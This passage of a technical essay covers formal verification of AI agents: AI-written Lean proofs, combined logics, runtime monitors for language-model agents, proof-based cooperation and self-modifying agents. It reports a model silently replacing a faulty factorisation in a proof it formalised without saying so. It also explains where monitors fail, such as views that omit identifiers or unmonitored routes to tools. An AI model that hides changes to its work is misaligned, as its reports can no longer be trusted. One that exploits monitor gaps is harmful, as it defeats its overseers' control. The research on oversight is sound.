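The maintenance agent would violate all these assumptions. In the two-action version above, *ask* always results in approval, because an action can have only one outcome in a given mental state. The proof that the agent eventually applies the change therefore holds only for an approver who never refuses. The safety proof shows only that the agent doesn't come to believe it has applied the change before it believes it has approval. Whether those beliefs are true depends on the approver, the messages and the server, which the logic doesn't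 model.

### What AI-written proofs do to the cost

AI systems that write formal proofs have considerably weakened the usual objection to proof assistants, which is that they require too much expert labour. The Blocks World proof illustrates this objection.

In August 2026, OpenAI's staff still helped to formalise proofs in Lean, and in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* they take responsibility for the proofs' correctness. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said that its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and that formalisation and verification took another 17. These are the company's own figures for an unreleased model. They also measure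 elapsed time rather than cost, which may have been large if many copies of the model worked in parallel.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, and that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

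Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. Mint reports that OpenAI revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but told *Scientific American* that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Infobae, he was concerned about the proofs without a Lean version, which were the majority.

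AI-written prose proofs therefore have the same weakness as human ones, and there are far more of them to read. In a proof assistant, it does not matter who wrote the proof or how many attempts failed. Much of what Jensen found tedious, such as checking that each of five actions preserves a property, looks suitable for such a model. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from mathematics in Lean. Most of it also comes from one company, which has published its successes but not the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. More than half of the main results had no Lean proof at release, although OpenAI promised to add more, so formalisation was not yet automatic even there.

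A Lean proof may also differ from the text it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \geq 0$ for $x \geq -1$ and asked for a Lean version of the argument. The faulty proof relied on the incorrect factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which gives $-1$ at $x = 0$ instead of 1. The model returned a valid proof, but it used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, without mentioning the change, so the Lean proof does not confirm the original argument.

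Bastounis and his co-authors found similar differences in the Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the written paper bounds the first $m$ derivatives of a solution using $m+4$ derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean lemma uses $m+5$ and reaches its weaker bound by a different calculation. They claim only that the Lean code cannot be used to verify the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs.

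This mismatch is mostly harmless for a company that wants to verify an agent, because the company cares whether R1 holds, not which argument proves it. It can let an AI system write any proof of R1, provided that people write or carefully read the definitions and the theorem. In the Blocks World example, they would have to read the framework's general definitions, the initial beliefs and goals, the conditions and effects of five actions, the frame axioms and one theorem, but not the proofs.

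Mathematics and agent verification differ most in their definitions. Mathematicians have used the terms in a famous conjecture for decades, and many of them would notice a wrong definition. A model of the maintenance agent is new, and perhaps three people will ever read it. Suppose an AI system writes both the model and the proof, and gives *apply* a condition that can never be true. The modelled agent then never applies anything, so R1 holds and the kernel accepts the proof. Jensen's consistency test would not catch the mistake either, because a description with an impossible action is still consistent. The company would discover it only by comparing the model with the program, or by trying to prove that the agent eventually applies an approved change.

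## The case for using several formalisms together

The company's options so far are a rich language, in which somebody has to supply each proof, and small logics that a model checker can handle but that each leave out at least one requirement. Some researchers think it could combine several formalisms instead. It could use a logic of time for R1 and R2, add operators for knowledge and ability to cover R3 and R4, and write ordinary code with a clock for R5. It could then either merge the logics into one or keep separate tools and combine their verdicts.

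### Small logics and rich logics

In *Battle of the Logics*, Kooi and Verbrugge write a dialogue in which a fictional designer of multi-agent systems asks several logicians which logic to use. A temporal logician recommends temporal logic on interpreted systems and sees no need for anything else. A dynamic logician recommends dynamic logic, whose operators correspond to programs, but also thinks different logics can complement each other, as geometry and topology both study space without competing.

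The logicians and the designer disagree most about how much one logic should cover. A mathematical logician considers it unwise to combine many aspects of an agent in a single logic, because theorems about such a logic are very hard to prove. The dynamic logician adds that a complicated system may contain mistakes that nobody notices. This matters to the company because a proof of R1 from inconsistent axioms is worthless. The designer worries instead that a small language makes basic concepts laborious to express, and that a logic covering only part of what is needed may not be much use.

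The dynamic logician suggests developing a small logic for each aspect, then extending or combining these logics. A philosophical logician objects that some concepts make no sense alone. An obligation is usually an obligation to do something, and it may lapse once the action is done, so a logic of obligation without actions leaves out something crucial. The dynamic logician replies that researchers did develop the logics of obligation and action separately, and that epistemic logic also succeeded on its own.

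The maintenance agent gives both sides some support. R1 concerns only the order of events, so a logic of time is enough. But R3 requires that if the agent does not know of an approval, it does not apply the change in the next step. R3 needs a merged logic because it connects knowledge with time, and separate tools for each could not check it.

### Fusion, embedding and fibring

The 1996 panel report by d'Inverno and colleagues describes three ways of merging two logics. The simplest is fusion, which takes the smallest logic that contains both and lets formulas mix their operators freely. A model has one set of states and a separate relation for each operator, with no connection between the relations. In a fusion of logics for time and knowledge, one relation leads from each state to its possible successors, and the other links states that look the same to the agent.

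*Fusions of Description Logics and Abstract Description Systems* (Baader, Lutz and colleagues, 2011) contrasts two ways of combining description logics, which describe classes of things and the relations between them. In a fusion, each relation belongs to only one of the two logics, while in a union, operators from both may use the same relation. Suppose one logic can express "some approver is a manager" and the other can express "at most one approver". In the union, one can describe a change with an approver who is a manager, an approver who is not, and at most one approver. The two logics interact through the shared relation, so no change fits this description. The description is ungrammatical in the fusion, though one can still combine "some approver is a manager" with "at most one requester".

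The second technique, embedding, places one logic inside the other. This is unrelated to embedding a logic in HOL. Operators of the outer logic can apply to formulas of the inner logic, but not the reverse. If epistemic logic is placed inside CTL, R3 is still allowed, because its knowledge operator applies only to the proposition $\mathit{ok}$. "The agent knows that the request will eventually get an answer" is not allowed, because it has a temporal operator inside a knowledge operator.

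Dov Gabbay's fibring is more general and also works for logics with different kinds of models. To evaluate a mixed formula, one moves back and forth between the two kinds. For "eventually the agent knows $\mathit{ok}$", one follows a time line to a later point, switches to the epistemic model at that point, and checks whether $\mathit{ok}$ is true in every state the agent considers possible. The inference rules of both logics apply to mixed formulas.

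When two logics are combined, the rules they share can destroy a distinction that one of them was designed to make. Classical and intuitionistic logic have different implications, written $\rightarrow_c$ and $\rightarrow_i$. In both logics, we can prove "if $p$ then $q$" by assuming $p$ and deriving $q$. Suppose that $p \rightarrow_c q$ is true. If we assume $p$, we can derive $q$, and so conclude $p \rightarrow_i q$. The same argument works in the other direction, so the two implications become equivalent and the intuitionistic one becomes classical.

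### What carries over to a fusion

Spaan (1993) reports in *Complexity of Modal Logics* that fusions of normal modal logics inherit decidability, completeness (every valid formula is provable) and the finite model property (every satisfiable formula has a finite model) from their components. Normal modal logics are the standard family to which epistemic logic belongs. Baader and colleagues extended the decidability result to most description logics in the literature. A designer who fuses two decidable logics of these kinds therefore gets a decision algorithm for the fusion without having to invent one.

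Combining logics may still make satisfiability harder to decide. For one agent, satisfiability in S5, the standard logic of knowledge, is NP-complete, no harder than in propositional logic. For a fusion of two copies of S5, one for the maintenance agent and one for the approver, it is PSPACE-complete. Repeating the knowledge operator adds nothing with a single agent, because knowing that one knows something is equivalent to knowing it, but with two agents each further level of nesting, as in "the agent knows that the approver knows that the agent knows", makes a new statement. Spaan showed that under reasonable conditions a fusion of logics in PSPACE is also in PSPACE, so the complexity usually rises no further.

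### Two decidable logics with an undecidable combination

Patrick Blackburn and Edith Spaan found a much worse case, which Kooi and Verbrugge use as a warning. The first of the two logics is a weak dynamic logic with two basic programs, called *right* and *up*. Both are deterministic, so each leads from a state to at most one state. The formula $\langle\pi\rangle\varphi$ means that some execution of program $\pi$ ends in a state where $\varphi$ is true. The program $\pi;\rho$ runs $\pi$ and then $\rho$, and $\pi \cap \rho$ makes only moves that both programs can make. The second logic has a single operator $A$, where $A\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true in every state of the model. Satisfiability is in EXPTIME for the first logic and in NP for the second, so both are decidable.

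The combination contains the formula

$$A\,\langle(\mathit{right};\mathit{up}) \cap (\mathit{up};\mathit{right})\rangle\,\mathit{true}.$$

This formula requires that, from every state, going right and then up leads to the same place as going up and then right, so the states behave like the squares of an infinite grid. Given a finite set of square tiles with coloured edges, further formulas under $A$ can require that every state have exactly one tile and that its colours match those of its neighbours to the right and above. The whole formula is satisfiable exactly if copies of the tiles can cover an infinite quarter of the plane with matching edges. No algorithm can decide this for every set of tiles, so satisfiability in the combined logic is undecidable.

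Neither logic could do this alone. The programs provide the steps that a formula describes, and without $A$, a formula can describe only a limited number of steps from its starting state.

The theorem that fusions of decidable logics are decidable does not cover this example. The combination has no axioms that connect the two logics, but $A$ is about every state in the model, including those that *right* and *up* can reach, so its meaning already connects them. Baader and colleagues therefore list logics with such a universal relation among the exceptions to their theorems.

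A designer of agents is unlikely to need the operator $\cap$, but may well need knowledge and time together. Suppose an agent remembers everything and can always tell what time step it is. Then

$$K\bigcirc\varphi \rightarrow \bigcirc K\varphi$$

is true, which says that if the agent knows $\varphi$ will be true at the next step, it will know $\varphi$ when that step comes. For several agents who never forget, and with an operator for common knowledge, Halpern and Vardi proved that the logic of knowledge and time is highly undecidable. They conjectured that weaker temporal operators would help. Spaan showed that it stays highly undecidable even if "always" is the only temporal operator.

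### BDI logics and de Rijke's doubt

A bridge principle is an axiom that connects operators from different logics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Combining Logics* gives the example of "ought implies can", which connects obligation with possibility. Maarten de Rijke's doubt from the 1996 panel applies to such axioms, because he was sceptical about combining logics whose concepts interact.

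BDI logics are an obvious test, since beliefs, goals and intentions do interact. Dziubiński, Verbrugge and Dunin-Kȩplicz (2006), in *Complexity issues in multiagent logics*, studied a logic called TeamLog, whose axioms for a single agent's attitudes include

$$\mathit{INT}\,\varphi \rightarrow \mathit{GOAL}\,\varphi, \qquad \mathit{INT}\,\varphi \rightarrow \mathit{BEL}\,\mathit{INT}\,\varphi, \qquad \neg\mathit{INT}\,\varphi \rightarrow \mathit{BEL}\,\neg\mathit{INT}\,\varphi.$$

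In one part of TeamLog, everything an agent intends is also one of its goals, and the agent has correct beliefs about what it does and does not intend. Satisfiability for this part is PSPACE-complete, as it is for many modal logics with one operator. The proof turns each axiom into a condition on models. For example, the axiom that an agent believes it intends whatever it intends requires that any world compatible with its intentions in some situation it believes possible also be compatible with its actual intentions. An algorithm can enforce these conditions while it searches a tree of possible worlds, and the tree stays shallow enough for the search to use only polynomial memory.

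TeamLog also covers teams, with operators such as common belief, which means that everyone believes something, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. Satisfiability becomes EXPTIME-complete with these operators, as it does with common belief alone. For the part of TeamLog that covers individual attitudes, satisfiability becomes NP-complete if operators may nest only to a fixed depth, and takes linear time if the number of propositions is also fixed.

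De Rijke was therefore too pessimistic about this case, but the result does not refute his general point, because Dziubiński and colleagues had to prove it for these particular axioms and could not derive it from a transfer theorem. In a later paper, Dziubiński notes that the PSPACE result holds for basic BDI logics without a temporal or dynamic component. The company can use such a logic to check whether its rules about intentions and beliefs are consistent, but not to state R1, R2 or R3.

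These complexity results also matter less to a company that only wants to check one finite model, because they concern satisfiability, not model checking. Kooi and Verbrugge's temporal logician similarly asks why anyone would want to model everything at once. One can model how the system changes over time and interpret knowledge on that model without first developing a complete theory of how time and knowledge interact.

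### Separate monitors with separate views

Instead of merging formalisms, specifiers can write each requirement in the formalism that suits it. On the 1996 panel, d'Inverno and Luck supported this "multi-paradigm" approach, which d'Inverno and colleagues trace to Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. They expected the main difficulty to be keeping the separate descriptions consistent.

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, applies this approach to runtime monitors for agents that use language models. His Python framework, AgenticRV, works in four steps:

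1. An adapter in the agent's software turns each tool call or message into an event in a common format. Before some actions it can hold the action until a decision arrives.
2. Each monitor receives its own view of the events. The framework drops events and fields that the monitor does not need, and translates the rest. A temporal monitor may get a few true-or-false values, while an ordinary program gets the full text of a report.
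3. The framework translates each monitor's verdict into "permit", "reject", "inconclusive" or "error".
4. A policy combines the verdicts, for example by blocking the action if any mandatory monitor rejects it.

The policy uses only the translated verdicts, so the company can replace a monitor with one written in a different formalism. The decisions stay the same as long as the new monitor gives the same responses, including failures and time-outs.

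A view that leaves out too much makes correct verdicts impossible. Let $H$ be the set of event histories that can occur, $\mathit{obs}(\tau)$ the monitor's view of a history $\tau$, and $b(\tau)$ the right answer to the monitor's question. Ferrando proves that a monitor can be right on every history in $H$ if and only if

$$\forall \tau, \tau' \in H:\ \mathit{obs}(\tau) = \mathit{obs}(\tau') \Rightarrow b(\tau) = b(\tau').$$

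The proof takes three lines:

- A monitor's answer depends only on its view, so it has the form $f(\mathit{obs}(\tau))$ for some function $f$.
- If $f$ is always right and $\mathit{obs}(\tau) = \mathit{obs}(\tau')$, then $b(\tau) = f(\mathit{obs}(\tau)) = f(\mathit{obs}(\tau')) = b(\tau')$.
- Conversely, if the condition holds, let $f(w)$ be $b(\tau)$ for any $\tau$ in $H$ with $\mathit{obs}(\tau) = w$. All such $\tau$ give the same value, so $f$ is always right.

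The condition closely resembles the definition of knowledge in an interpreted system. It requires the monitor, treated as an agent whose local state is its view, to always know the right answer.

The condition matters for R5, under which an approval must be recent and name the right change. Suppose the approver approves change A at 12:00, and at 12:04 the agent tries to apply either A or a different change, B. If the monitor's view omits the change's identifier, both cases appear as "approval at 12:00, attempt at 12:04". R5 permits applying A and forbids applying B, so every monitor with this view gives the wrong verdict on one of them, whatever its formalism. A cautious monitor could reject both, which would prevent violations of R5 but block a legitimate change.

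The view should also include the time of each event, since otherwise an approval four minutes old looks the same as one forty minutes old. Counting events is a poor substitute because, as Ferrando points out, an approval can appear more recent than it is if the framework filters out some events, such as diagnostic checks.

### Testing two monitors together

Ferrando tested the framework on an incident-response agent that can save a checkpoint, repair a system and send a report outside the company. The first monitor used Reelay, a tool for temporal specifications, to check this formula at each step:

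$$(\mathit{repair} \Rightarrow O_{\leq 6}\,\mathit{approval} \land O_{\leq 3}\,\mathit{checkpoint}) \land (\mathit{report} \Rightarrow \neg\mathit{secret}).$$

Here $O_{\leq k}$ means "at most $k$ steps ago". The second monitor was a short program that compared the report's destination with a list of permitted hosts and searched the text for a string marking a secret key. It was not given the approvals, and Reelay was not given the destination or the text.

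Seven scripted sequences of actions contained 28 safe requests and six unsafe ones. All six unsafe requests went through without monitors, and two went through with either monitor alone. Reelay missed a forbidden destination and a secret report that other software had wrongly labelled as public, while the program missed a repair without approval and one with a stale approval. The two monitors together blocked all six unsafe requests, and no configuration blocked a safe one.

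A second experiment tested almost the same fault as in the R5 example. The agent was allowed to send a report on an incident only after an approval for that incident. With the full view, the monitors blocked all six unsafe requests and permitted both safe ones. After Ferrando removed the incident's identifier from the temporal monitor's view, the monitors permitted a report on one incident after an approval for another. When he instead hid the approvals, which came from a different part of the system, the monitors blocked both safe reports.

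The design also has to handle blocked requests. A monitor for "the agent never requests an unapproved change" registers a permanent violation after the first such request. If the policy blocks every action after a violation, the agent can do nothing more, even after a valid approval. Ferrando's temporal monitor instead checks only whether the current request is acceptable given the history. In the tests, the agent could send a public report after the monitors had rejected a secret one.

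These experiments show that the parts work together as designed, but they are weak evidence about safety in practice. Ferrando wrote both the requirements and the action sequences, and the comparisons used no language model. A small Llama model chose the actions in four further runs, one for each scenario. The tests covered only one temporal tool and one hand-written program, with requests arriving one at a time. The guarantee that no unsafe action takes effect also requires every action to pass through a gate that can hold it, so the guarantee fails if there is an unmonitored route to the same tool.

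Monitors of this kind can enforce R1 and R5. R3 and R4 are not properties of single runs, so the company would have to check them on a model in advance. The panel's worry about consistency then applies. Suppose the model makes $\mathit{ok}$ false when the approver withdraws an approval, but the monitor's record of approvals ignores withdrawals. The model checker may confirm R3 and the monitor may work as specified, yet the monitor will let the agent apply a change that no longer has approval. Neither tool can detect the mismatch, so somebody has to compare the two definitions of approval.

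## When the agent itself has to carry out the proof

So far, a person or a tool outside the agent has carried out every proof. But some agents have to prove something before they can act, so they need a logic of their own. *Formal Methods in DAI* calls this logic an internal language, and calls the logic a designer uses to reason about the agent an external metalanguage. Singh and his co-authors would ideally use one logic for both, but they expect the internal language to be less expressive so that the agent can reason quickly.

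An agent that should act only on correct proofs needs a mechanical way to check them. Prose proofs cannot be checked this way, so prose is unsuitable as the agent's internal language, even though a language model can read and write such proofs. A small dedicated logic is often enough. For example, the maintenance agent could check each plan against an LTL formula for R1 before carrying it out. The agent needs a richer logic when it deals with another program that also acts on proofs, because it must then reason about what that program can prove. That program may be somebody else's or the agent's own successor.

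### Two programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose two companies share a network link, and each has a maintenance agent that downloads updates at night. Each agent can limit its downloads or use the whole link. If both limit their downloads, each company gets a benefit of 2, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one agent limits its downloads, its company gets 0 and the other gets 3. Whatever the other agent does, an agent gets its company 1 more by using the whole link, so both companies end up with 1 although both could have had 2. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with limiting downloads as cooperation and using the whole link as defection.

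The agents may do better if each can read the other's source code before it chooses. An agent could cooperate only with exact copies of itself. Nobody can exploit such an agent, but it defects if the other company adds even a comment to its copy of the code. An agent could also simulate its opponent, but if the opponent does the same, neither simulation ever finishes.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies agents that look for proofs instead. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers, so PA can express statements about what a program does or whether a proof exists.

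Write $\Box\varphi$ for "there is a proof of $\varphi$ in PA". (In earlier sections the same symbol meant "always".) With $C$ for cooperation, $D$ for defection and $X$ for any opponent, FairBot's rule is

$$\mathit{FB}(X) = C \ \leftrightarrow\ \Box\,(X(\mathit{FB}) = C).$$

The rule refers to FairBot's own source code, which is possible because a program can contain a complete description of itself. If everything provable in PA is true, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only when its opponent does.

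### Why two FairBots cooperate

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that he and the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he saw consider the question all got it wrong at first. Mutual defection seems to be the answer because each FairBot waits for a proof about the other and neither makes the first move.

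The reason is Löb's theorem: if $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ is provable in PA, then $\varphi$ is provable in PA. Its proof uses a self-referential sentence $\psi$ for which PA proves

$$\psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi).$$

Three facts about provability are also needed. Whatever follows from provable statements is provable, the existence of a proof is itself provable, and PA can prove both of these facts about itself. The argument inside PA is then short:

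1. Suppose $\Box\psi$. Then $\Box\Box\psi$, because the existence of a proof is provable, and $\Box(\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi)$, because of what $\psi$ means. Together these give $\Box\varphi$.
2. By assumption $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, so step 1 yields $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$.
3. The result of step 2 is equivalent to $\psi$. So $\psi$ is provable, and therefore $\Box\psi$ is too.
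4. Steps 2 and 3 give $\varphi$.

Now take two FairBots, perhaps written by different companies. Let $A$ be "the first cooperates with the second" and $B$ "the second cooperates with the first". Barasz and colleagues derive cooperation as follows:

1. By the two agents' rules, $\Box B \rightarrow A$ and $\Box A \rightarrow B$.
2. Therefore $(\Box A \land \Box B) \rightarrow (A \land B)$.
3. A proof of $A \land B$ contains a proof of each part, so $\Box(A \land B) \rightarrow (\Box A \land \Box B)$.
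4. Steps 2 and 3 give $\Box(A \land B) \rightarrow (A \land B)$.
5. By Löb's theorem, $A \land B$.

Both agents cooperate because FairBot acts on a proof of cooperation, even though mutual defection may look just as consistent with the two rules. If each agent instead defected exactly when it could prove that the other defects, the same five steps would show that both defect.

The derivation uses only the agents' rules, not their code, so FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate. Barasz and colleagues show that they cooperate even when they search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as those systems have enough in common.

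### Calculating a match in GL

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, an agent that cooperates with everybody, although it would lose nothing by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, an agent that always defects:

$$\mathit{PB}(X) = C \ \leftrightarrow\ \Box\,(X(\mathit{PB}) = C) \land \Box\,(\neg\Box\bot \rightarrow X(\mathit{DB}) = D).$$

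Here $\bot$ is a contradiction, so $\neg\Box\bot$ means that PA is consistent. PrudentBot may assume this in the second proof, even though Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that PA cannot prove it.

All four agents are what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. Their rules can be written in the provability logic GL, a decidable modal logic in which $\Box$ means "it is provable that". A modal agent's rule combines statements about the opponent's moves, either against the agent itself or against simpler modal agents, and every mention of a move must be inside a $\Box$.

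The boxes guarantee that a match has exactly one outcome. Without them, two agents with the rule "I cooperate if and only if you do" could both cooperate or both defect, and if one agent copies its opponent while the other does the opposite, no outcome is consistent. Barasz and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier proposal by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, who used model checking to look for consistent outcomes. In GL, a circular definition has one solution, up to provable equivalence, if all its circular references are inside boxes.

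One can find the outcome by filling in a table from row 0 upwards. In each row, $\Box\varphi$ counts as true if $\varphi$ is true in all earlier rows, so every boxed statement is true in row 0. The agents' rules then determine their moves in that row. Once a boxed statement is false, it stays false, so in a match with $k$ boxed statements the table can change at most $k$ times. When two successive rows agree on all boxed statements, all later rows are the same, and their moves are the actual outcome. The table below shows the first agent's move.

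| Match | Row 0 | Row 1 | Row 2 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D |
| PrudentBot without the consistency assumption, against FairBot | C | D | D |

In the second match, DefectBot defects in every row. "It is provable that DefectBot cooperates" is true in row 0 because there are no earlier rows, so FairBot cooperates there. From row 1 on, the statement is false and FairBot defects.

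Row 0 represents the possibility that PA is inconsistent, in which case everything is provable. FairBot defects against DefectBot in every row except row 0, so PA alone cannot prove that FairBot defects. PrudentBot therefore needs to assume that PA is consistent, which rules out row 0 and lets it find the proof. Without this assumption, PrudentBot would defect against FairBot and even against itself.

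Two members of the group wrote a program for such calculations and used it to check the paper's results. The agents use the richer logic, in which no algorithm can decide every question, while the designer predicts their behaviour in a small decidable one, which is the reverse of what Singh and his co-authors expected.

### What modal agents leave out

A modal agent's move depends only on what PA can prove about its opponent's behaviour, not on the text of the opponent's program. The agent that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is therefore not a modal agent, because it treats two programs differently even if they provably always make the same moves. GL also has no quantifiers, so a modal agent cannot follow a rule such as "cooperate only with opponents that nobody can exploit", which quantifies over all agents. Barasz and colleagues list the study of such rules as an open problem.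 A modal agent also could not use R5, which compares times.

A guarantee that holds among modal agents may also fail outside that class. For example, JustBot cooperates with an opponent if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. JustBot does exactly as well as FairBot against modal agents, since they cannot distinguish the two. But a program that compares source code can cooperate only with FairBot, and so exploit JustBot. A company that tested its agent only against modal agents would miss this weakness.

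Most of the theorems about modal agents apply to all of them, for example that a modal agent always makes the same move against provably equivalent opponents. GL can express single matches but cannot state these general theorems, so Barasz and colleagues prove them in ordinary mathematical prose. For one claim, about agents that are slow to cooperate, they give only a sketch in a footnote because the full proof had grown too long. The program that calculates matches cannot check these proofs.

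### Agents with a limited search

FairBot as described cannot be run in practice, because its search never ends if no proof exists. Barasz and colleagues assumed that versions with a limit on proof length would behave the same way. Critch proved a theorem of this kind for $\mathit{FairBot}_k$, which considers only proofs of at most $k$ characters and defects if it finds none.

Let $\Box_n\varphi$ mean that $\varphi$ has a proof of at most $n$ characters. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem concerns a statement $p(k)$ with a parameter $k$ and a computable function $f$ that grows fast enough. If

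$$\forall k:\ \Box_{f(k)}\,p(k) \rightarrow p(k)$$

is provable, then for some number $\hat{k}$ it is also provable that $p(k)$ holds for every $k > \hat{k}$. To apply this to two copies of $\mathit{FairBot}_k$, let $p(k)$ be "they cooperate" and let $f(k) = k$. The agents' rule supplies the premise, so they cooperate once $k$ is large enough. If $k$ is too small for any relevant proof, both defect.

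Critch extends the result to agents with different code and different limits. Each agent must cooperate whenever there is a proof within its limit that the other cooperates, and that limit must increase with the length of the other's code. Any two such agents cooperate if their limits are high enough.

The theorem guarantees that a proof exists but gives no quick way to find it. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about $10^{1699}$ strings of 1,000 characters. An agent could examine only the most promising candidates, but it might then miss a proof, and the theorem would no longer apply to that agent. Barasz and colleagues also describe the perfectly reliable exchange of source code as artificial. Each company in the example would need some assurance that the code it received is the code the other agent runs.

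### The Löbian obstacle

The maintenance agent may also have to install updates to itself, and R1 should hold for every later version. This is manageable if the updates leave the approval mechanism unchanged. Fallenstein and Kumar, in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, describe a system that accepts an update only with a proof that the new version is safe until the next replacement. The system also compares the code to check that the mechanism for replacements, including the proof checker, is unchanged, so the designer has to verify that mechanism only once.

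The difficulty begins when an update may change the mechanism as well. Suppose that the agent and its successor both act only on a proof, in a formal system $T$, that the action is safe. The agent can't go through the successor's future actions one by one, because a more capable successor may choose actions that the agent cannot foresee. It needs a general argument:

1. The successor takes an action only if $T$ proves that the action is safe.
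2. Whatever $T$ proves is true.
3. So every action the successor takes is safe.

To use step 2, the agent must prove $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ in $T$, where $\varphi$ states that some action is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can do so only if it can already prove $\varphi$. If it could prove $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ for every $\varphi$, it could prove every statement, including "installing an unapproved update is safe". An agent with a consistent logic therefore can't use this argument to approve a successor with the same logic, even an exact copy. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). A "tiling" agent approves the construction of very similar agents, which may do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

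One way round the obstacle is to give each version a slightly weaker logic than the one before. An agent with the system $T_{100}$ can prove that $T_{99}$ is trustworthy, so it approves a successor that uses $T_{99}$, and so on down to $T_0$. This limits the number of updates in advance.

That may not matter much in practice, as a reviewer for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, suggested. A company that updates its agent every week needs only about 5,200 levels for a century. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) includes the reviewer's comment and a reply by Soares, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit behind most of this research. Soares agreed that finite levels help in a sense, but said that adding them treats only a symptom, and that MIRI wanted to understand why current models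 of reasoning cannot handle self-reference.

### A reflection principle in HOL4

A reflection principle is a statement of the form "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$". In 2015, Fallenstein and Kumar implemented one in the proof assistant HOL4. They place one copy of higher-order logic inside another. Inner HOL is a formal object that one can prove theorems about, and outer HOL is the logic in which one proves them. The principle then has this form, where $\Box_{\mathrm{inner}}$ means provability in inner HOL:

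$$\text{outer HOL proves}\quad \mathit{Large}(\mu) \Rightarrow (\Box_{\mathrm{inner}}\,\varphi \Rightarrow \varphi).$$

$\mathit{Large}(\mu)$ is an assumption about the size of a type $\mu$, and $\varphi$ may not mention $\mu$. The first part of the proof is that inner HOL is sound, meaning that whatever is provable in it is true in all of its models. Kumar and three colleagues proved this in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*. For the second part, Fallenstein and Kumar wrote about 1,800 lines of code that construct a particular model and prove that $\varphi$ has the same meaning there as in outer HOL. So if $\varphi$ is provable in inner HOL, it is true in that model and therefore in outer HOL.

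The size assumption is needed because, by Gödel's theorem, HOL cannot prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that $\mu$ is larger than HOL's basic type of individuals and that its size is a strongly inaccessible cardinal. This means that $\mu$ is uncountable, that any set smaller than $\mu$ has fewer than $\mu$ subsets, and that the union of fewer than $\mu$ such sets is also smaller than $\mu$. The natural numbers satisfy everything except uncountability, because a finite set has finitely many subsets and a finite union of finite sets is finite. The usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, cannot prove that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists.

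An agent can use this principle only once. A proof in inner HOL may not assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, so a successor that reasons in inner HOL cannot use the same argument to approve its own successor. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore give the assumption a parameter. Let $L(0)$ mean that $\mu$ is at least as large as the type of individuals. Let $L(t+1)$ mean that $\mu$ is strongly inaccessible and contains a smaller set that satisfies the conditions of $L(t)$. Let $\mathit{Safe}(t, v)$ mean that version $v$, and any versions it permits, are safe for $t$ updates. The stronger principle is that, for every $v$,

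$$\Box_{\mathrm{inner}}\big(\forall t.\ L(t) \Rightarrow \mathit{Safe}(t, v)\big)\ \Rightarrow\ \forall t.\ \big(L(t+1) \Rightarrow \mathit{Safe}(t, v)\big).$$

Suppose the maintenance agent accepts version $v$ only with a proof of the formula inside the box. The company can verify the first version, $v_0$, by induction:

- For $t = 0$, it shows by ordinary verification that $v_0$ is safe before any update.
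- For $t + 1$, it assumes $L(t+1)$. Any version $v$ that $v_0$ accepts comes with the required proof, so by the principle $\mathit{Safe}(t, v)$ is true. One update to $v$ and $t$ more after that make $t + 1$, so $\mathit{Safe}(t+1, v_0)$ is true as well.

The company has now proved for $v_0$ the same formula that $v_0$ requires of its successors. A successor with the same mechanism can therefore pass the test by the same argument. The larger assumption is one level stronger and the update uses up one level, so the two cancel out.

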